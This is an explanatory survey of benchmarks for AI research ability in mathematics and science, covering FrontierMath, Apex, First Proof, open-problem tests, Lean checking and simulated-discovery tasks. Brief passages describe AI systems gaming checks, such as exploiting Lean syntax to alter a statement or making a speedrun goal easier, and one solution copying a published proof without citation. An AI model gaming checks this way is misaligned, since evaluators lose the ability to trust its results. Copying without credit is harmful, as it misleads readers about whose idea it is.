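The October results already cast doubt on that division, since finding a proof that had eluded specialists for decades takes more than technical work. But solving 372 listed problems does not show whether a model could have compiled a good list itself. A fair comparison with human mathematicians would also have to recognise that many of them spend their careers on questions that others asked.

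It is harder to say whether AI systems can build theories, meaning new concepts and methods that help with many problems. Quanta Magazine reports that within days of one AI result earlier in 2026, related techniques had solved other important problems, which suggests that the result contained a reusable idea. The Riemann proof could contain many such ideas. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described it as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years. Until then, nobody can say how much of the proof is new theory and how much is an enormous combination of known methods.

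### Physics, chemistry and biology

Success in contests is more likely to carry over to research in mathematics than in other fields, because open problems, like exam questions, are stated precisely and can be settled by reasoning alone. A program can also check a proof within a day, which gives developers a reliable training signal and everyone else a reason to believe the result.

No program can check in the same way whether a new drug works or why a reaction fails. Someone has to do the experiment, which may take months and still leave several explanations open. Progress in mathematics therefore doesn't automatically carry over to such questions. The Navier–Stokes result, for example, settles a question about the equations that physicists use for fluids, but only measurements can show how well those equations describe a real fluid.

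The natural sciences have no equivalent of the October release to compare with the near-perfect scores on the physics olympiad. FrontierScience offers the closest comparison, but its Research set includes no laboratory work or images and little hypothesis formation. The best models of 2025 passed a quarter of these limited research tasks. They did best in chemistry on both sets, but with only 20 Research questions per subject, differences between the sciences could easily be due to chance.

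The most celebrated AI achievement in these fields is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it is too specialised to answer olympiad questions, so its success can't show whether olympiad scores predict discoveries. If anything, it shows that an AI system can be extremely valuable to science without the general problem-solving ability that olympiads measure.

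Olympiad results may predict research ability less well in the sciences than in mathematics, because AI benchmarks normally leave out the practical exams, which are the part of a science olympiad closest to research. Among human competitors, the link between olympiad results and major prizes is also much weaker in chemistry and biology than in mathematics.

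## Do newer or harder problem sets measure more?

Harder problem sets can separate the leading models again, but usually not for long. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, models solved less than 2% of it. By September 2026, the best model scored 98% on its hardest part. Tests that take problems from mathematicians' research and have specialists read the proofs come closer to measuring research ability than tests that are only harder. But these tests still supply the question, so they don't measure whether a model can choose a good one.

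### Problems that models failed

The simplest way to make a harder test is to keep the problems that current models get wrong. In August 2025, the MathArena team gave leading models problems from that year's major high-school competitions. The 12 problems that none of the models solved became a benchmark called Apex. Another 48, which at least one model had failed, became the Apex Shortlist. Every problem in both sets has a final answer that a program can check.

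Apex remained difficult for about eight months. By spring 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported best scores of 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which introduces a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, lists MathArena's published results as of 18 September, when Claude Opus 4.8 had 81.25% on Apex and GPT-5.5 had 80.21%. These scores are consistent with eight attempts at each problem. If so, the two models differ by one correct answer out of 96.

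Selecting problems that a model failed also makes a test look harder than it is. A model with a 30% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt will fail four attempts in a row on about 24 of them, since 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. Its recorded score on a test made of those 24 is zero, but with one more attempt at each it would solve about seven without having improved. Luck of this kind can account for only the first part of a rise to 80%.

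The selection also affects comparisons between models. Apex consists of problems that the models the team tried in August 2025 failed to solve reliably. A model with different weaknesses would have an advantage over those models, even if it was no better at mathematics overall. Faulty problems are another risk, because every model fails a problem whose answer key is wrong. Apex problems are also still contest problems, with all the clues that the exam format provides.

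### Replacing tests as they wear out

The MathArena team now argues that researchers should maintain "evaluation platforms" instead of publishing one benchmark at a time. The maintainers run new models as they appear, retire tests that no longer distinguish between models, and add others. They also publish the models' full answers so outsiders can look for faults. The team still actively maintains only one test from the original 2025 MathArena paper, Project Euler, which gets new problems every week. The best model's average across the platform rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later.

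Changing the problems makes progress harder to measure, because the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% on ArXivMath's questions from January to April 2026 and 83.63% on its June questions. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the questions or from chance.

Platforms also need ongoing funding, preferably from somebody with no stake in the results. *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that tests tend to drift towards what is easiest to grade. Replacing an old test with a new one of the same kind does not correct this.

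### FrontierMath

FrontierMath uses problems that expert mathematicians wrote for it, not problems from published contests, and Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the fourth is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

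The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program that returns a number, a formula or another mathematical object. A checker then marks the answer right or wrong. This makes grading easy, but every problem must have one definite answer that a computer can compare with the key, and nobody grades the argument behind the model's answer.

Although experts wrote the FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. At that rate, the highest possible score would have been about 67%. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The new version has 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in the fourth.

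Models nearly saturated the corrected version within about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, which would mean it failed one of the 41 private problems. In an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, the writer Benjamin Todd put the best FrontierMath score by September at 94%, compared with the 32% he had predicted for the end of the year.

Another weakness is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Other companies cannot prepare with the same material, so comparisons between companies are less reliable than one might expect from a benchmark with private problems. OpenAI's access does not show that it trained on the problems.

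CritPt uses a similar design for physics, with new research-level problems from working physicists and answers that a program can check. It is one of nine tests in the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the model's index score as 61, but this is not a physics score because the index also covers banking tasks, programming and general knowledge. CritPt also shares FrontierMath's basic limit, because a physicist has already turned the research question into a problem with a known answer.

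### First Proof's trial in February 2026

First Proof, organised by the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, uses problems that mathematicians needed to solve in their own research. They have solved the problems but not yet published the solutions, so models cannot have seen the answers.

*First Proof* (2026) introduced a first set of ten questions, with the answers posted online in encrypted form. Anyone could work on the questions for a week with any AI system. The paper described the set as an experiment, not yet a benchmark.

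Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. But nobody graded the solutions formally, some were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much people had helped. OpenAI said that for some problems it had submitted the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". The trial therefore showed that AI systems could solve some of these problems, but not how often a system would do so alone.

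### The June round

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test in the second round themselves. The ten problems came from fields as different as computability theory and metric geometry, and each had a human proof of at most eight pages. Before testing, the contributors recorded what was new in their proofs and how long they took.

The contributors also tried their problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit. None of the models solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually chose. First Proof therefore has some of Apex's selection bias, but probably much less, since only two candidate problems dropped out at this stage.

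The four systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds built at universities. Each had 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard to judge the 39 solutions. Two or three referees judged each solution without being told which system had written it. The possible verdicts were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the first two counted as a pass. A solution with a mathematical error could pass only if the referee trusted a specialist to fix the error without another check.

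ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best, with passing solutions to six problems. It submitted nothing for a seventh because of a fault in OpenAI's service, but its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved that problem on its own. This is probably why *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best result as "six or seven". ChatGPT and the scaffold from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) produced passing solutions to the same five problems, although UCLA's run cost $4,799 and ChatGPT's cost $117. Princeton's scaffold, which had technical faults, produced one passing solution.

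The best solution was to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation. The original proof that the equation has at most one long-run equilibrium had taken four to five weeks. ProofCouncil proved a slightly stronger result by a different method, and all three referees called its proof essentially flawless. At the other extreme, ChatGPT's attempted proof of a statement in metric geometry relied on a theorem that was practically the statement itself, and the paper it cited for that theorem does not contain it.

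### Missing citations

Referees reported missing or incorrect citations in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. The clearest case was a problem about folding a strip into a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz had adapted the problem from his own published theorem, and three systems solved it by translating his earlier proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. UCLA's solution cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT cited him, but only as background to a different part of the proof.

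All three solutions passed because the organisers had told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" for poor citations. That rule is reasonable for a test of correctness, but a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution as plagiarism, so a pass does not mean that a mathematician could publish the result. Missing citations also make it harder to tell whether a system had a new idea or found one in the literature.

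### Why only public models took part

First Proof accepts only publicly available models and requires the code of any scaffold to be open. Williams told Howlett that a public service has to test what the public can get. These requirements also let the organisers run the systems themselves and make sure they get no human help.

The drawback is that the results can lag behind the best existing systems. Google's Aletheia, which specialises in mathematics, could not take part. Howlett reports that in the February trial, companies' internal systems had far outperformed their public models. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that an unreleased OpenAI model had found the counterexample for Erdős's unit distance problem in May, before the June test. The June scores are therefore a good guide to what a mathematician could use that month, but not to what AI could do.

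### Nine out of ten by October

The third round, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced negative marks. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A blank answer or an admittedly incomplete proof scored zero. Claiming a false proof therefore scored worse than leaving the answer blank, which better reflects how a false proof affects a colleague who has to read it.

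| Round | System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
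| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer five of the problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Three of its five submissions were correct. Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model, made major errors in every solution. Costs fell. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. Citations also improved, but First Proof (2026) still judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

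The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking changed. Ten problems is also a very small sample. If each round is a random sample of research problems, the standard error of the gap between nine and seven is about 1.7 problems, nearly as large as the gap. ProofCouncil led in both rounds, which makes a real advantage more likely, but neither round alone could establish one.

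*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) says First Proof probably gives research mathematicians the most comprehensive picture of AI's abilities, though it is too new to extrapolate from. First Proof may be close to saturation, since at least one system solved each of the October problems. The next round is due in January 2027 and will test open-weight systems separately.

### Problems that nobody has solved

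Open problems have no fixed ceiling, because mathematicians have a practically unlimited supply, some far harder than anything AI has solved. Training data cannot contain their solutions, which do not exist yet. However, answers are hard to mark because there is no answer key.

In July 2026, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can verify. A typical task is to construct an object that is very hard to find but easy to check, such as whole numbers that satisfy an equation. An editorial board of mathematicians sorts the problems into four levels of importance. At the lowest level, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two teams must have worked on it. A solution at the highest level would interest most mathematicians, whatever their field.

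Epoch AI removes a problem once somebody solves it and does not give models percentage scores. This suits a test meant to record discoveries, but it makes models hard to compare. Once one model gets credit for solving a problem, an equally good model released a month later cannot get credit for it.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead uses a fixed list of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the main database of Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four models solved none.

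A score this close to zero distinguishes between models as poorly as a nearly perfect score does. A model that solves none of 68 problems could have a true success rate of up to about 4%, so the test cannot show that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four.

The list also went from almost too hard to partly used up in five weeks. Epoch AI announced it on 1 September, and OpenAI's release of 6 October solved many of the problems at once, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* records. The published solutions may now enter the training data of later models.

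### What a failure means

A model that fails an open problem may have lacked an idea, run out of budget or been given an impossible task. An examiner knows that an exam question has a solution and roughly how hard it is, but nobody knows either about an open problem. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of its open problems cannot be solved in the form the test requires, because the object sought may not exist or may be too large to check.

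How hard people find a problem is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for AI systems, even when a solution is known. Two mathematicians spent four to five months on the lattice problem in First Proof's June round, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Larry Guth solved the metric geometry problem in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it, but no system made substantial progress. Williams suggested that the problems the systems left unsolved were not necessarily harder, only further from the existing literature, according to the Chinese news report *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026).

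Experts can still learn something by reading failed attempts. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said in the same report that on some problems the models never found one clever idea in the human solution, while on others they had the right approach but could not complete the details. A pass rate would not show that difference, and nobody could check for it on an open problem, because there is no human solution to compare against.

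A problem listed as open may already have been solved, because the label only means that the person who keeps the list knows of no solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who keeps the list of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing papers that he did not know about, SiliconANGLE reports.

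Announcements of successes also rarely include the number of problems the model tried, though a few larger tests do. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* reported that an AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (about 3%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (about 9%). *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) proposes testing models on conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. This would give a success rate for ordinary research questions that counts all failures, including those nobody can explain.

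### Proofs that a program checks

Machine-checked proof removes most of the marking errors that affect human referees and LLM judges. ArXivLean, part of MathArena, uses it to test models on 41 results from papers posted in March and April 2026. A language model translates each result into the proof language Lean, and an expert checks the translation. The models being tested then write the proof, with tools for running Lean, searching its libraries and saving intermediate results. A separate program checks that they have proved the original statement and have not exploited Lean's syntax to change its meaning.

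GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each scored 17% in spring 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 15%. These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability. Many of the results use concepts that nobody had yet written in Lean, so one proof can require thousands of lines of code. Epoch AI gave this as one reason for not using Lean in its first set of open problems, since it wanted to measure mathematical skill separately from skill in formalisation.

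A valid proof is also of little use if the formal statement does not match the original. For example, n − 1 is always less than n in ordinary arithmetic. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for them, so a careless translation of this statement is false when n = 0. A model could then earn credit for disproving a true statement. Only a person who understands both versions can confirm that they match.

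Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem can take longer than verifying the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release had a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This check was easier for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had vetted its formal statement before the proof existed.

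### Does difficulty repair construct validity?

Making problems harder mostly postpones saturation if that alone changes. Apex lasted about eight months and FrontierMath less than two years, and in both the task is still to find a definite answer that the examiner already has. A high score on either is better evidence of strong problem-solving than a high score on the AIME, but it is just as unclear how much of that ability carries over to research.

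Harder tests can still reveal differences between models that score the same on contests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on AIME 2026. On *TCSAlgBench*, which requires research-level proofs and counts how many a model finds over five runs, GPT-5.5 scored 18.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 4.5%. This shows only that the test separates the two models. It could do so by measuring, for example, how well models sustain long arguments, which is only part of research.

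First Proof improves construct validity in a way that harder problems alone cannot, because its problems come from real research and specialists judge the whole argument. It does not test whether AI systems can find good conjectures and definitions, which its organisers, Abouzaid and colleagues, consider at least as important as proving theorems. They say they have no concrete proposal for testing either ability.

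A new proof of an open problem is itself a contribution to mathematics, so there is little need to show that the result predicts one. It is less certain how far success on one kind of open problem extends to others. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians are studying what makes Erdős's problems unusual, to work out how AI might change the rest of the field. The same doubt applies to Epoch AI's open problems, since they lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and AI may be especially good at problems whose answers a program can verify.

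## How can the rest of scientific work be tested?

A written contest problem begins after much of a scientist's work is over. The examiners have already chosen the question, cleared away irrelevant details, supplied reliable data and checked that there is an answer. Contests therefore leave out large parts of research:

- choosing a question that is worth the time
- turning an untidy situation into a model
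- designing and running experiments
- interpreting noisy data
- noticing that a question has no answer
- keeping a project going for weeks

Researchers have built tests for most of the other parts of scientific work, and AI systems do much better on some than on others. In October 2026, the best model chose machine-learning experiments more efficiently than human experts did. But the best AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools) were much worse at explaining puzzling scientific observations than the scientists who had studied them.

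### What the practical papers would add

The practical exams in the science olympiads already test some of these skills. A student may have to decide how many readings to take, over what range, and whether a strange reading is a mistake or a real effect.

AI benchmarks normally leave out the experimental part of science Olympiads, so a model's nearly full marks on IPhO theory don't measure how well it would do on the other 40% of the exam.

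An AI system could take a practical paper by controlling a robot, though a clumsy robot might lower a good model's marks. It could also give instructions to a person, who would have to follow them literally, without correcting bad ones. The practical would still be an exam, because the examiners have already tried the apparatus and know that the measurement works in five hours. But it would have an official marking scheme and results from students who did the same experiment, and few tests of laboratory skill have both.

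### Choosing a question

It can take decades to find out whether a question was worth asking, so Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses experts' opinions instead. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the proposals, experienced researchers rated them, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. Claude Fable 5 had the highest agreement among the models, at 60% on its highest reasoning setting, while guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the 95% range for its score is about 50% to 70%, so the model probably did better than guessing but worse than another researcher would.

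The researchers' first ratings matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose after they discussed their ratings and Anthropic kept only those they were confident about. This makes the labels more reliable but removes contested proposals, where good judgement might matter most. A model that spotted a promising idea most experts dismissed would lose marks for it.

### Choosing experiments

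The choice of experiments is easier to judge because the results arrive within hours or days. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and keeps the exact tasks secret to prevent contamination.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reports the result. The first model then designs the next experiment, and this continues until the project has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall. Because Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code for every model tested, differences in score should mostly reflect the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

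The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same limits and the same programmer, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

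The main score measures how efficiently a model uses computing time. If the expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model's score is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so most of the recent gain is in efficiency.

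The experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging noisy results. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

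Researchers seldom have a clear running score, so Jaffe and Sherburn made messier versions of four tasks by hiding the scoring rule and the data for checking progress. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. No experts tried the messier versions, but they would probably have slowed down too.

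Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature to check how original the submissions were. It found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 submissions by AI models, or in any of the experts' submissions. This lack of novelty may therefore reflect what works best in 40 hours of computing more than a weakness of AI.

### Discovering a law by experiment

Simulated worlds can test whether a model can find a law it hasn't been taught. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) altered 12 known physical laws to make 108 new ones. In our world, for example, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance divides the force by 4. If the exponent were 1.5, it would divide the force by about 2.8. An agent could discover the altered law by varying the distance while keeping the masses fixed, then varying each mass in the same way.

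Each law appears in three settings, which gives 324 tasks. In the simplest, the agent measures the quantity directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system, and the agent must infer it from the system's output, using other equations it is given. An LLM judge checks whether the submitted formula has the right form, ignoring the values of physical constants.

GPT-5 found 75.9% of the laws overall, including 90.3% of the easy ones in the simplest setting but only 40.3% of the hard ones in the most complex setting. Accuracy also fell sharply when the measurements contained small random errors. The lowest noise level tested, 0.0001, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16%.

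The altered laws in NewtonBench still resemble familiar ones. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 stranger worlds, with features such as invisible particles, forces that change over time and extra dimensions. The agent places particles, observes their paths with 5% noise, and submits a program that predicts their motion and a written explanation. To pass, the agent needs a program error below 10% and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1 from an LLM judge using a human-written rubric.

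Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' motion more accurately but passed only 36.4% in five attempts. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and adjust its numbers instead of reconsidering the law itself. Both models did worst when something important was hidden, such as an extra kind of particle.

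The team also replaced the models' chosen experiments with random ones. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did worse with random experiments, so their own choices must have been informative. The change made little difference for the open-source models.

Noise can do less damage than the NewtonBench result suggests. In one world with 26 particles, Opus 4.7 explained the physics well with 50% noise, because it detected the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect. In a world with two particles, explanations became much worse once noise exceeded 20%.

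Agents can reach correct answers while handling evidence badly. Wiemann and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues, which examined agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and changed their conclusions after a refutation in only 26%. Scoring only the final answers would not reveal these failures, just as it does not reveal bad proofs behind right answers.

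Simulated worlds are also much simpler than laboratories. Wiemann and colleagues point out that theirs contain few particles and no faulty instruments. Averaging repeated measurements removes most of the random noise in a simulation, but it does not reveal the error in a badly calibrated balance, which gives the same wrong weight every time. NewtonBench also comes with a proof that its tasks are solvable, a useful guarantee that contests provide too.

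### Explaining untidy observations

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., 2026) is built from 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved, in six fields including neuroscience, astrophysics and the physics of ice. In one problem, several models of a fusion reactor predict different power outputs under the same conditions, and the agent has to find out why. It has four hours, one GPU and a scientific simulator for running experiments.

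The agent submits an explanation and a program that makes predictions. Two LLM judges first check that the explanation obeys basic scientific constraints, and if it breaks any of them, the overall score is zero. The program then has to predict held-out data, and the judges decide which of 306 questions about the phenomena the explanation can answer.

| | Best AI result | Published human work |
|---|---|---|
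| Overall score | 29.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 63.7% |
| Accuracy of predictions | 47.4% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 48.8% |
| Scientific questions answered | 42.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 69.7% |

The agents predicted almost as well as the scientists' own models but showed much less understanding. Fable 5.1 also broke at least one basic constraint on 15 of the 26 problems. The human baseline has a large advantage, though, because it consists of the progress scientists have made on each problem with no four-hour limit, and some of the questions came from their findings. The gap therefore shows how far agents limited to four hours fall behind existing research, and a scientist with the same limit might fall behind it too.

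Good predictions can also come from a bad theory when the data are real measurements. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a task on how gold captures neutrons of different energies. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max produced the best-fitting formula, but the formula included a second peak that is absent from the data, and it scored zero for scientific validity. On another task, about the structure of the proton, seven of 14 models proposed laws that were fully valid but scored zero for fit. A test that measured only fit would have ranked the gold formula first and given the seven valid laws no credit.

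### Repeating published research

Replication tests cover more of a project than a single experiment does. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) describes one such test, PaperBench, in which a system must reproduce published results from a research question and a short description of the methods. The system has to fill in details that the description omits, write and run the code, and notice when something has gone wrong. An LLM judge then marks the work with a rubric.

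A replication task has a known answer, like a contest problem. The paper or its code may also be in the model's training data, and a failed replication may mean that the original result was wrong. Jin and colleagues object that such tests don't reward new discoveries. That does limit what the tests can show, but much of a scientist's work is getting someone else's method to run.

### Laboratory biology

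Questions about laboratory work are a weak substitute for doing it. LAB-Bench, a benchmark for practical biology, consists of multiple-choice questions. They can show whether a model knows how to interpret a figure or plan a protocol, but not whether it can deal with problems that arise during an experiment, such as a contaminated sample.

In a controlled study, researchers randomly assign beginners to do an experiment, such as growing cells, with or without a model's help, and count how many in each group succeed. This tests whether the advice still works when the person following it is clumsy and has poor equipment. The study requires a laboratory, supplies and perhaps weeks of work. Beginners vary so much that a small study could easily miss a real benefit, and a failure could be due to the advice or to the person who followed it.

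A simulation is far cheaper. In ActiveSciBench-Chem, an agent studies a reaction driven by an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical change. The agent can vary the temperature, the acidity and the concentrations of five substances, and it has to find the equation for the reaction's starting speed. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.1% accuracy for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. This result shows skill at planning measurements and fitting an equation, but not at handling practical problems such as spoiled enzymes or mislabeled tubes, which the simulation leaves out.

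### Making progress on an open-ended goal

Jin and colleagues propose tests in which a better score is itself a scientific advance. Their example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and August 2025, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three. Several of their methods, including a new training algorithm called Muon, were also useful elsewhere.

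OpenAI's o3 wrote and improved about 900 programs. The fastest took 172.68 seconds, against the human record of 175.2, mainly because it stored some large tables of numbers with less precision. In shorter runs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also beat the record, with times between 173.28 and 174.78 seconds.

These margins are small, and choosing the fastest of hundreds of programs favours lucky runs, so such records need repeated timings. The three models' times are also too close to rank them with confidence. But the test is meant to find real improvements, which are useful whichever model finds them.

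A program can also reach the goal unfairly by making it easier. To prevent this, the test system supplies its own data and formula for measuring the model's errors. This blocks the simplest tricks but also rules out real improvements to the formula. Few scientific goals are as easy to define as a training time, so the method would be hard to apply to a question such as why a drug works in some patients but not others.

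### Unanswerable questions and long projects

Nearly all contests, simulated worlds and replication tests are built around something to find. In mathematics, BrokenArXiv is an exception because it uses false statements. A simulated laboratory could easily include similar cases, such as two unconnected quantities, or two possible laws that the available experiments cannot distinguish. The correct answer would be to report that the quantities are unconnected or that the experiments cannot settle which law holds. A test would need to mix such cases with ordinary ones, or models could learn to give up.

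The tests are also short by the standards of research. TasteVal allows five days and EurekaBench four hours. Even in TasteVal, many runs stop improving early. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.1, the newer model, makes better use of a long project, but neither result shows how the models would perform over several weeks, when a researcher may have to abandon the original plan or wait for a colleague.

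### Which tests are close to saturation?

| Test | Best result | Human comparison | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveSciBench-Chem | 90.1% (Gemini 3.7 Flash, November 2026) | None in the main results | Close to saturation |
| NewtonBench | 75.9% (GPT-5, 2025) | None in the main results | Easy laws nearly saturated |
| DiscoverPhysics | 26.4% on one attempt (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) | None in the main results | Much room left in May |
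| TASTE | 60% (Claude Fable 5) | 77% | Room left, but a low ceiling |
| EurekaBench | 29.8% (Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026) | 63.7% | Much room left |
| TasteVal | 2.3 times expert efficiency (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) | Best expert attempt = 1 | Past the experts, no fixed maximum |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 172.68 seconds (o3, 2025) | 175.2 seconds | No fixed minimum, but gains are now small |

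ActiveSciBench-Chem is probably the closest to saturation, since the 90.1% came from a small model. NewtonBench is partly saturated. In November 2026, Muse-Glimmer-30B, another small model, found 94.4% of the easy laws in the simplest setting but 16.7% of the hard laws in the most complex one. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better on both.

DiscoverPhysics could saturate quickly too. GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of its worlds on one attempt, and GPT-5.5, released a month later, passed 21.7%. Researchers agree with only about 77% of TASTE's labels, so a model that scored much higher might have learned one group's preferences.

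Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal's tasks so that the best possible result is far beyond what the experts achieved, which leaves models room to keep improving. But comparing models with the experts becomes less useful once models quickly reach the experts' best results. The team therefore compares new models with Claude Opus 5 and converts the result back into human terms.

### What realism costs

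Human baselines are expensive. An expert's attempt at a TasteVal task cost $9,123 on average, so 24 attempts would cost about $219,000. Each task also took about 30 hours to build. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so six runs on each of the eight tasks would cost about $13,500. Zheng and colleagues spent about $10,000 on all their NewtonBench experiments, which covered 11 models.

That money buys only eight tasks, which is why the range for Opus 5.5 is so wide. A model can be many times more efficient than the experts on one task and far less efficient on another, so a different choice of eight could change the average a lot. More runs on the same tasks would not reduce this uncertainty. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's score.

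Results also depend on the software around the model. Yu and colleagues wrote a scaffold that makes a model list its hypotheses, record which observations support or contradict each one, and review them all before it answers. On NewtonBench, this raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 37.7% to 53.0%. With another small Google model, the share of runs in which the model kept a hypothesis despite identifying evidence against it fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. A low score with a basic scaffold may therefore understate what a model can do.

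Giving models more tools does not always help. When Zheng and colleagues let models run code, GPT-4.1 improved from 5.8% to 18.9%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. The stronger models seemed to stop looking for the right formula and use the code to refine one that was good enough. In TasteVal, by contrast, Opus 4.8 did about equally well whether it wrote the code itself or gave instructions to a separate programmer.

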